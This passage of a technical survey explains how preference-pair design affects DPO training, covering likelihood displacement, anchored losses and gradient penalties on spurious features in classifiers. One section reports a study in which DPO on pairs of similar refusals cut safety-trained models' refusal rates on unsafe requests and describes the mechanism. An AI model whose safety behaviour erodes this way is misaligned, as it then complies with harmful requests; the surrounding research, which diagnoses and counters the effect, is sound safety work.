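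L = −ln σ(r_w − r_l),  where r_w = β · ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)).

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and r_l has the same form as r_w. Both rewards start at zero and then measure how much more or less likely training has made each answer.

Suppose a user supplies a list of restaurants and asks how many are in Paris. The preferred answer is "Paris has three restaurants" and the rejected one is "Paris has two restaurants". A language model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over its words (treating each word as one token), so the difference between the two answers is

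ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l)
= [ln P(Paris) − ln P(Paris)]
+ [ln P(has | Paris) − ln P(has | Paris)]
+ [ln P(three | Paris has) − ln P(two | Paris has)]
+ [ln P(restaurants | Paris has three) − ln P(restaurants | Paris has two)].

The first two brackets and their gradients are zero whatever the model's probabilities. The last is small if the model gives "restaurants" about the same probability in both contexts. Nearly all of the signal then comes from the number. If the rejected answer had been "Hmm, I count two!", no terms would have cancelled, and the loss would also have penalised the hesitation and the exclamation mark.

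However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The table shows two ways training could change the word after "Paris has".

| | "three" | "two" | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Outcome A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Outcome B | 10% | 6% | 84% |

If we ignore the small last bracket, the gap is β · ln 5 in both outcomes, so both have the same DPO loss. But in outcome B, the correct answer is half as likely as it was before training.

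### Light revisions of the model's own answers

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) build close pairs with a method called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they want to train, writes an answer, and GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, revises it. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision the preferred one. They instruct GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's answer, to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy the parts that need no correction.

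In one pair, Llama counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three, and the revision corrected the number. But the revision also changed "we can use" to "let's consider" in the opening sentence and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The pair therefore differs in more than the count, and only the words before "we can use" cancel exactly.

The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways of building pairs from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For the "on-policy judge" set, Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. The "off-policy judge" set used answers from other models and the judgments already in UltraFeedback. For the "stronger preferred" set, GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer from scratch, which was always preferred to Llama's.

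They also varied the loss, to deal with the ambiguity between outcomes A and B. Their anchored preference optimisation (APO) controls the direction in which each answer's probability should move. One version, APO-zero, raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one:

L = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l).

The other, APO-down, lowers both answers but lowers the rejected one more:

L = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l).

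APO-down is for cases where the model already writes better answers than the preferred ones. This was a real possibility with the off-policy set, because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of its preferred answers.

The researchers trained Llama for 18 passes through each dataset and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. In the table, "shared tokens" is the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both answers divided by the number in either. The edit distance is in characters. The last three columns give the change in accuracy on the June 2024 version of the benchmark, in percentage points, averaged over the 18 tests.

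| Training pairs | Shared tokens (%) | Edit distance | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11 | 1,108 | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| On-policy judge | 39.06 | 1,258 | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Off-policy judge | 18.05 | 1,203 | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| Stronger preferred | 24.35 | 1,607 | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 7.65 points, from 41.45% to 49.10%, which closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. That is the best of 18 tests with CLAIR pairs and APO-zero, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works. With the same pairs, DPO never gained more than 0.55 points. On the August 2024 questions, CLAIR with APO-zero again had the highest average gain, at 4.39 points, but DPO on CLAIR pairs gained 2.77 on average and the off-policy set with APO-down gained 3.52. The on-policy set did better than CLAIR on AlpacaEval 2.0.

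CLAIR pairs also differ more than the method's goal of minimal contrast suggests. The two answers in a pair share only slightly more tokens than two independent answers from the same model, although the paper describes them as much closer.

The comparison between CLAIR and the "stronger preferred" set is the most informative. GPT-4-turbo produced the preferred answers in both sets and Llama the rejected ones, so the strength of the winning model cannot explain the difference in results. Under DPO, the "stronger preferred" pairs did about five points worse than CLAIR on the June questions and seven points worse on the August ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answers limits how well DPO can do. That may be right, but good preferred answers were not enough here. When the researchers trained Llama to imitate GPT-4-turbo's answers, without any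 rejected ones, accuracy rose by up to 2.45 points, so the answers themselves were useful and the damage came from contrasting them with Llama's.

### What the model learned from the pairs

A plausible explanation is that the model trained with DPO learned GPT-4-turbo's style from the "stronger preferred" pairs, since style always indicated the winner, and learned to be more correct from the CLAIR pairs. But the benchmark gain alone does not establish this. More than half of the 7.65 points came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Revised chat answers are unlikely to have taught the model that much trivia. Perhaps it became more willing to guess, or began to phrase its answers in a form that the grading model recognised.

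Some correlates also survived the revision. Llama's answers were 966 characters longer on average after DPO on CLAIR pairs, and 341 characters longer after DPO on the on-policy pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had discarded revisions that changed the length too much, but a small, consistent increase would pass this filter. GPT-4-turbo had also edited every preferred answer, so traces of its style still predicted the winner. Planting a phrase in some of the preferred answers, as Liu and colleagues did for reward models, would have given a more direct test.

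Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, come closer to measuring what DPO teaches. They paired answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT with answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a weaker model, and labelled the same pairs twice, once with a reward model choosing the winner and once with Gemma always winning. Before DPO, Llama-3.2-1B had a length-controlled win rate of 14.2% on AlpacaEval. This rose to 20.0% after DPO on the reward model's labels, but fell to 10.3% after DPO on the labels that always favoured Gemma.

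To find out why, they had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's answers before and after training and name the three most prominent differences. With the reward model's labels, 34% of these were improvements in relevant qualities such as helpfulness or truthfulness. With labels that always preferred Gemma's answer, only 23% were, and this second model also picked up Gemma's habits, such as using more emojis. Both datasets contained the same texts, so the labels alone determined whether the model learned more of the correlates. This supports the stylistic explanation for the failure of "stronger preferred" pairs.

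It does not show that closer pairs help, because the pairs were equally close in both datasets. Huang and Goyal tested closeness separately, by sampling five answers per prompt and choosing the pair with the highest value of

(σ(r_Δ) − 0.5) / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1).

Here r_Δ is how much higher a reward model scores the preferred answer than the other answer, e_Δ is the edit distance between them in tokens, and p_Δ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the untrained model gives them. The score is therefore higher for pairs with a large difference in quality and few other differences.

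For Llama-2-7B-Chat, training on the pairs with the largest reward lead raised the win rate from 12.6% to 22.4%, and the pairs with the highest score did no better. When the researchers ignored the reward lead and chose the closest pairs, the win rate reached only 14.8%. The closest answers often differed too little in quality for the model to learn anything from them.

Choosing pairs by the full score helped by about two points when Llama-3.2-1B supplied its own answers, but it hardly affected what the models learned. In six comparisons, the share of relevant improvements changed by −1.3 to +2.6 points. Each percentage comes from 200 pairs of answers, so random variation alone could produce changes of about this size. The direct evidence that closer pairs change what models learn from DPO is therefore weak, though these pairs were still far from minimal, with average edit distances of more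 than 330 tokens.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that DPO can backfire when the two answers are similar. They study likelihood displacement, in which training widens the gap between the two answers but makes the preferred one less likely, as in outcome B. The lost probability can go to answers that are just as good, which does no harm, or to answers that mean the opposite.

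In their simplest experiments, each run used a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answers were one word long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39% and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never". These figures are averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

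The explanation involves the same kind of cancellation that makes minimal pairs attractive. Just before choosing a word, a language model represents the context as a list of numbers, h, and scores each word by the dot product of h and that word's vector, W. A DPO step on a one-word pair moves h in the direction W(preferred) − W(rejected). Whatever the two words have in common cancels, including their shared meaning of disagreement.

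Suppose the first number in each vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. "Never" is a stronger and more emphatic refusal than "No", so moving from "Never" towards "No" increases agreement as well as reducing emphasis. The direction is (−1, 0) − (−1.5, 1) = (0.5, −1), and one step of that size has the following effects.

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
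|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 80% | 72.7% |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 10% | 2.6% |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 10% | 24.7% |

"No" is now 28 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, so the loss has fallen. But "No" has become less likely, and the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled. Real training also updates the word vectors, which favours the preferred word, so displacement occurs only when the similarity between the words outweighs this effect.

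Whole answers can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and had each model write two answers to every request. They labeled refusals as preferred over other answers and used a reward model to break ties. Because the models had already been through safety training, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so the drops had nothing to do with over-refusal or attempts to correct it.

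### A score for similar pairs

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let S_w be the sum of the representations h from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and let S_l be the corresponding sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w.

Higher scores predict more displacement. The first term reflects how much lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's, and the second reflects how much raising the probability of each token in the preferred answer also raises the others. The formula simplifies their theorem by setting the coefficient of each product to 1. In the theorem, the coefficients depend on the model's predictions, but most were positive in the models and datasets they checked.

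Length strongly affects the score. Nearly all the representations have positive dot products with each other, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms. The researchers therefore filtered with a version that uses averages instead of sums.

They tested the score by training on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with higher scores always reduced the preferred answers' log-probabilities more, while training on pairs with low scores increased them.

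In the SORRY-Bench data, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. When the researchers kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more, so the remedy requires discarding at least 85% of the data.

These pairs also suggest that the conflict with CLAIR is partly about terminology. Two similar refusals differ in wording but not in the feature the training is supposed to teach, so whatever makes one preferred is at best a correlate of safety. In a minimal preference pair as defined here, the causal feature does differ, so one answer would refuse and the other would comply. Razin and colleagues' result is strong evidence against using pairs that lack this difference, but weaker evidence against pairs that differ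 in little else.

### Close in wording, close in representation

In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) showed through controlled experiments that pairs differing by only a few words can still cause displacement. In the restaurant example, suppose the model gives the last word, "restaurants", a probability of 95% after "Paris has three" and 90% after "Paris has two". The gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, so DPO raises the word's score with a strength of 0.05 in the preferred answer and lowers it with a strength of 0.10 in the rejected one. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the net effect makes "restaurants" less likely in both. Over a long shared ending, such losses can outweigh the gain on the number.

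Closeness in wording differs from closeness in representation. "No" and "Never" are different tokens with nearby representations. Two refusals can mean the same thing while sharing few words, and inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its wording. When Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance instead of CHES, the ranking did not predict displacement, and the preferred answers became more likely in almost every group.

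That result may not carry over to true minimal pairs, which are rare in UltraFeedback because its answers usually come from different models. When two answers differ only in one late word, their representations are identical before that word, so S_l is close to S_w and CHES is close to zero. Dissimilar answers of equal length mostly score well below zero. Very small edits therefore tend to produce high scores, though larger edits can too. Computing CHES for CLAIR pairs would show where they lie in this range.

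The harm from displacement also depends on the task. Razin and colleagues point out that in mathematics, where few answers are correct, almost any displacement does harm. The same is true of the restaurant count, because most of the words that gain probability in outcome B are wrong. Pairs that isolate a factual error, though especially attractive for teaching the right feature, are therefore also especially vulnerable to harm from displacement.

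### Whether anchoring helps

APO-zero is designed to rule out outcome B, but it does not do so at the start of training, when all rewards are zero and its gradient points in the same direction as DPO's. If a step in that direction lowers the preferred answer's probability, both methods will lower it on their first step.

DPO and APO-zero differ later in training. DPO multiplies the push on both answers by the same factor, σ(r_l − r_w), so both pushes fade together as the gap grows. APO-zero multiplies the push on each answer by its own factor, σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is largest when r is zero. Once the rejected answer is much less likely, the push against it fades, while the push in favour of the preferred answer continues. This fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' measurements on held-out pairs, where the rewards under DPO at first followed those under APO-zero, then dropped towards the lower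 ones under APO-down.

The MixEval-Hard scores suggest that this control is useful for CLAIR pairs, where APO-zero beat DPO by 4.6 points on average in June and 1.6 in August. Even with this control, the "stronger preferred" pairs lowered the average June score. An anchor can keep the preferred answer likely, but it does not indicate which features made that answer better.

*Smaug* uses a similar anchor, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. A simpler anchor is to add ordinary imitation of preferred answers to the DPO loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, imitation prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that with an imitation term, the reward of preferred answers stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 while that of rejected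 answers fell to −14.2. The study had no run without the term, so it cannot show how much of this stability the term produced.

Newer losses are designed to limit the problem more directly. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds shortcomings in imitation terms and the *Smaug* loss, and proposes a loss that guarantees a lower bound on the preferred answer's probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of online posts with a loss called SquaredPO. Across 92,900 preferred summaries, displacement was consistently milder than with DPO, and the difference grew during training. Neither result shows that the model learned the intended feature, because preventing displacement is a separate task from redirecting a penalty.

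Filtering can hurt performance outside safety training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback scored 9.37 on a test of alignment. Selecting 90% of the pairs by CHES lowered the score to 8.13, and selecting 50% lowered it to 6.16. The paper argues that developers should keep difficult pairs and change how they train on them. Razin and colleagues had left open whether their filter would help with general instructions, where displacement may often be harmless. In their refusal data, by contrast, most pairs had no safety-relevant difference for filtering to remove.

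Even a loss that handles each pair well may have side effects on other answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applied single DPO steps to individual pairs and found that answers with similar meanings also became more likely, while unrelated ones hardly changed. These effects overlap when training uses many pairs, which the paper suggests is another possible cause of displacement.

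### Training only on the corrected words

One way to avoid displacement is to keep the minimal edit and drop the penalty on the rejected answer. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for instructions about how a model should reason, such as to reason in Chinese but answer in English. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, starts to reason, and an editor finds the first place where it breaks the instruction. The editor replaces as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the reasoning complies. Training then raises the probability of the replacement tokens, while a separate term keeps the model's predictions elsewhere close to the original model's.

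The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on every token of the same corrected texts, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a whole piece of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model followed the reasoning instruction, and its accuracy without such an instruction on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Training | Familiar instructions | New kinds of instruction | Mathematics |
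|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| All tokens of the corrected texts | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Edited tokens only | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 30 | 60 |

The second and third rows use identical texts, so the comparison between them is unusually clean. It shows that concentrating the signal on the words that needed to change has a large benefit. The result for new kinds of instruction suggests that the model learned to follow such instructions more generally, not just to reproduce the formats in its training data.

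Part of the gap may reflect the strength of the signal. The loss in the third row averages over only the edited tokens, whereas the loss in the second row averages over a handful of edited tokens and long stretches of the model's own text. Giving the edited tokens more weight in ordinary fine-tuning would test this. A version that edits the texts again as the model improves reached 97% on familiar instructions but only 34% on new ones, so better compliance in training did not always carry over. Yakovleva and colleagues describe how to turn each edit into a DPO pair, but leave that comparison to future work.

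## Penalties on input gradients in image and table classifiers

Yakovleva and colleagues got their best results by concentrating the training signal on the words that needed to change. An annotator can also mark the parts of an input that should not affect the classification, such as the swearing in a forum comment. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) turned such marks into a penalty on the model's input gradients, the derivatives of its output with respect to each input feature.

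### The loss

The marks form a table A with one row per example and one column per input. A_nd is 1 if input d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = −Σₙ ln p(yₙ | xₙ) + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k ln p(k | xₙ)]² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label yₙ a high probability. The second adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes k, takes the rate at which this sum changes with each marked input, and squares it. The third is the general penalty on large weights θᵢ. The second term disappears if A contains only zeros, and if A contains only ones it makes the model less sensitive to all its inputs, much like an older technique called double backpropagation.

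In the forum classifier, p is the probability that a comment deserves a penalty, and the derivative in the second term is w_r · (1 − 2p). After the first training step in the worked example, w_r was 1.5 and a threat with swearing had p = 0.993, so the derivative is −1.48. The derivative of p itself, w_r · p(1 − p), is only 0.01, although swearing contributes nine tenths of the score. When a model is confident, a small change in any input barely changes its probabilities, even if the model relies heavily on that input. Input gradients generally have this weakness far from the decision boundary, which may be why penalising log-probabilities worked best in practice.

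An annotator could instead mark the relevant features, and the loss could encourage larger gradients for them. Ross and colleagues decided against this because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be elsewhere. An irrelevant feature's gradient should be zero.

A soft penalty lets the model keep using a marked input if the labels strongly support it, which helps when annotators make mistakes. Deleting the marked inputs would be even simpler, but it would not allow for those mistakes. The mask can also differ between examples, which matters when the correlate's position varies.

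### Three datasets with two possible rules

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with two hidden layers. Their first dataset, Toy Color, contains 5 × 5 pixel images with four possible colours. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are three different colours. In the other class, neither rule holds. Either rule is enough to classify every image, so the annotator decides which one counts as the correlate.

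Without annotations, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the masks marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule, though over a wide range of intermediate settings it mixed the two. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated images.

The evidence for this switch is where the network's largest gradients fall on 1,000 test images. The loss penalises those same gradients, so a network could in principle flatten them and still use the corners. However, the large gradients moved to the three relevant pixels in the top row rather than to irrelevant pixels, which suggests that the rule changed.

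Masks also affected how much data the network needed. When the researchers masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy on small training sets. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4.

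The other two datasets properly test the network on shifted data. Decoy MNIST adds a 4 × 4 pixel grey patch to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In training, the patch's brightness is 255 − 25y for digit y, so it reveals the digit. In the test set, the brightness is random. The network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary MNIST. Masking the patches brought test accuracy back to that baseline.

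Iris-Cancer is a table with 100 rows. Each row joins four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements of a breast tumour. One iris species is always paired with benign tumours and another with malignant ones. The network's average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows. After training with those four columns masked, the network had almost the same test accuracy with and without them.

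Both tests remove the link between correlate and label without reversing it, so the gains are good evidence of redirection. Ross and colleagues did not report a run with randomly placed masks, a control that other researchers later used in visual question answering. But general smoothing is unlikely to explain the results, because different masks had opposite effects on Toy Color.

### Setting the strength and finding other rules

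Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by their accuracy on held-out validation data. If those data contain the same correlate, a model that relies on it will score higher than one that doesn't, so this method favours a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. In their experiments, values in this range also gave the highest accuracy on the shifted test, and missing the range by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ₁ is much larger, the penalty outweighs the labels during training, and the model's predictions become no better than guesses.

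When nobody knows which features to mark, the model's gradients can supply the masks. The researchers train a first model without annotations and, for each example, mask every input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest. They then train a second model with these masks, add the inputs with its largest gradients to the masks, and repeat until accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing.

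In the forum example, plain gradient descent gives the threat a third of the weight of the swearing, so the first round masks only the swearing and the second classifier must use the threat. If Adam had made the two weights equal, the first round would have masked both features and left the second classifier nothing to use. Ross's thesis describes a failure of this kind, in which a network that could have separated two classes with either a horizontal or a vertical boundary learned a diagonal one, so both inputs had large gradients everywhere. He fixed this by training two models together and penalising the squared cosine similarity of their gradients. One model then learned the horizontal boundary and the other the vertical one.

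On Toy Color, the second model found the top-row rule. The third did no better than chance, but this may be because λ₁, by then a thousand times larger, outweighed the labels. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the baseline, but by the last round some models had gone back to using the patches. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable from one round to the next.

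This procedure finds several accurate models but gives no way to tell which is right. An expert still has to choose between them, and so supplies the information about the causal feature after training instead of before it. That may be easier, since people often recognise a bad reason they would not have thought to list.

### Flat spots between training examples

A gradient describes only how the model responds to very small changes. Suppose a forum classifier adds −4.5 to the score when r is below −1, adds 4.5 when r is above 1, and rises linearly in between. Every comment has r = 3 or r = −3, where the contribution is flat, so the gradient penalty is zero. But adding swearing to a polite comment raises the score by 9, as it did in the original classifier. A network can produce this step with only two ordinary hidden units.

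In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this problem for a simplified statistical model. Even when the derivative with respect to the irrelevant input was required to be zero at every training point, predictions still changed with that input unless the model strongly favoured smooth functions. They also trained a small network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should have mattered. With the gradient penalty alone, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at the training points but curved between them. A strong penalty on all the weights straightened it, but this can also suppress the causal feature.

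Decoy MNIST may have avoided this problem because its patches come in ten evenly spaced shades. To use the patches without incurring the penalty, the network would have had to learn a staircase function with ten flat steps, which is harder than learning a single step.

Heo and colleagues instead change the marked inputs and train the model to give the same correct answer. They make random changes, search for the most harmful change, or calculate an upper limit on the harm any change could do. In the forum example, a change of 6 in r turns a polite comment into one with swearing, so training now accounts for that step. This resembles counterfactual data augmentation, except that the edit changes the correlate and keeps the label.

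Random changes work less well when many inputs carry the same correlate. Suppose D irrelevant inputs each equal the label exactly, while one relevant input equals it apart from noise of variance 1/K. After training with random changes to the irrelevant inputs, a linear model gives the relevant one a weight of

K / (K + D).

With K = 10, this is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant inputs and 0.1 for 90. The model can average many disturbed copies of the correlate so that the disturbances cancel out. A patch of 16 pixels is such a correlate. Heo and colleagues therefore combine their method with the gradient penalty and report 20% to 90% fewer errors than the previous best method.

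Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the largest gradient in a region around each example:

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε.

Here m is the mask and ⊙ multiplies element by element. In the forum example, the region would catch the slope once ε exceeded 2. If the masked gradient is at most δ throughout the region, then no change to the marked inputs within it can move the output by more than δ · ε. (The paper derives a looser bound by assuming that small gradients imply small second derivatives. This is false in general, but the simpler bound doesn't need it.)

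Finding the exact maximum is impractical for real networks, so the researchers approximate it by sampling, searching, or calculating an upper limit. They report about 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods and say that annotating a fifth of the training examples can be enough.

### Correlates that share pixels with the cause

A mask works only if the correlate and the cause occupy different inputs. In a picture of a coloured digit, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so marking those pixels as irrelevant would also penalise the model for using the shape. Ross and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that a single pixel, or one component of a word vector, may mean nothing to an annotator.

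Rieger, Singh and colleagues address this in *Interpretations are Useful* (2019) by penalising a different kind of explanation, called contextual decomposition. It follows a chosen group of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and splits the final score into β, the group's contribution, and γ, everything else. Their method, CDEP, adds λ · |β − target| to the loss, with a target of zero for a group that should not matter.

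They tested it on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in the test. A single pixel can reveal colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels and left the network free to use combinations. The table also includes a skin-cancer task, scored by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one.

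| Test | No explanation penalty | Gradient penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST, accuracy (%) | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| ColorMNIST, accuracy (%) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 31.0 |
| Skin images without patches, AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

On ColorMNIST, only CDEP beat random guessing (10%), with an accuracy of 31%. That is still poor for digit recognition, so the network had only partly switched from using colour to using shape.

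The skin-cancer result is less informative than it looks. About half of the benign training images contain a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer. But a network trained without any of the patched images scored 0.88 on this test, only 0.01 above the ordinary network, so the patches had done little harm for a penalty to correct. Adding patches to cancerous images would have been a stronger test.

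The gradient penalty's low score is also hard to interpret. The penalty requires second derivatives, and memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and a low learning rate, and to skip a wider search of settings. The result shows that the method was impractical for a large image network on their hardware, but not that it fails in principle. CDEP does not always use less time or memory. On Decoy MNIST it took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data and 0.068 GB of memory, compared with 11.2 seconds and 0.046 GB for the gradient penalty. Its advantage appears when developers freeze the early layers and train only the last ones.

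Film reviews provided a cleaner test because the researchers planted the correlate themselves. They inserted "text" into every positive training sentence and "video" into every negative one, then tested the classifier on sentences without this link. CDEP raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%. When "he" and "she" indicated the label in about 2% of the training data, CDEP raised accuracy on test sentences with those pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%.

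The skin images also contained rulers, a correlate that nobody had marked. Doctors more often place a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancerous, and by a rough count rulers appeared in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. The networks learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer whether or not they were trained with CDEP, because an explanation penalty removes only the correlates that someone has noticed.

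Even when a known correlate is hidden from a network, it can still influence predictions through other inputs. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the ordinary network wrongly predicted that 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants would. Hiding race changed these figures only to 44% and 23%, because other inputs, such as age, are related to race. When the researchers instead used CDEP to increase the importance of race, so that the network could account for differences between the groups, the error rates fell to 39% and 20%.

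### Correcting a network that looked at the background

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) moved the gradient penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer responds to larger patterns but still preserves their position, so an annotator can mark a region of the image. The researchers also had an expert look at heat maps of what influenced a trained network and mark the regions that should not have mattered.

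The researchers' main case was a network that had to detect a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar-beet leaves. The network used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, including some that people can't see. Its accuracy was suspiciously high, at 99%. The heat maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently when the leaf was infected. A plant biologist marked the whole background as irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the network.

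Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%. To build a shifted test, the researchers replaced the background of each test image with a uniform colour:

| Replacement background | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The retrained network did better in both tests, but by 6 points in one and 32 in the other, so the size of the gain depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of colour. The tests are still better evidence than the new heat maps, which showed the network using the leaf, because the researchers had chosen λ₁ by looking at such maps, which partly ensured that the new ones would look good.

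The same approach failed for a second network that received only ordinary colour images. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable heat maps in every run. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, so the colour images may have contained too little evidence of the disease. A penalty on the correlate cannot help much if the learner has no usable causal feature.

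Schramowski and colleagues also compared the original gradient penalty with simple augmentation, on a version of Decoy MNIST that uses pictures of clothing. Test accuracy was 48% without correction. Adding one copy of each training image with the patch randomised raised it to 82%, and adding three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. When a program can edit the correlate this easily, the gradient penalty may offer no advantage over augmentation.

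### Few uses in language models

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 apply such penalties to language models. Ghitu and colleagues include text tasks with BERT. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) adds the average squared attribution of suspect words to a sentiment classifier's loss. A word's attribution measures its influence on the output. The paper also tests a second term that makes the model represent a text and its counterfactual version alike. The version without that term gave the best results on the hardest transfers between kinds of text.

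CDEP's text experiments used an older kind of network, and the method may be hard to extend to current language models. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that contextual decomposition needs custom rules for each type of layer and may not work at all with attention, which current language models depend on. Other researchers use gradients only for monitoring. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks each word's share of the total attribution on a fixed set of texts during fine-tuning, which can reveal growing reliance on a shortcut but does not correct it.

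No published method seems to penalise a reward model's input gradients at marked features. One obstacle is that a correlate such as length is not a word or group of words that a mask could mark. *CoLD* (2025) addresses length bias in reward models that score individual steps of mathematical reasoning. It instead combines an explicit penalty on length with a separate estimator that learns how much of the reward comes from wordy style.

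## Random annotations in visual question answering

Researchers in visual question answering ran the random-mask control that Ross and colleagues had left out. With methods similar to the gradient penalty, random annotations raised accuracy as much as human ones did.

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and picks an answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. The answer should depend on what the image shows. But people mostly ask whether something is in a picture when it is, so the opening words "Is there a" make "yes" a good guess even without the image. Many models of the late 2010s relied heavily on this correlate.

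### A test with reversed answers

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP (for "changing priors") in 2018 to expose such models. They sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their opening words. They then grouped each type's questions by answer and assigned whole groups at random to training or test. As a result, answers that are common for a type in training tend to be rare in the test. Among yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test. UpDn, a standard 2018 model, answered 84.0% of the training questions correctly but only 40.1% of the test questions.

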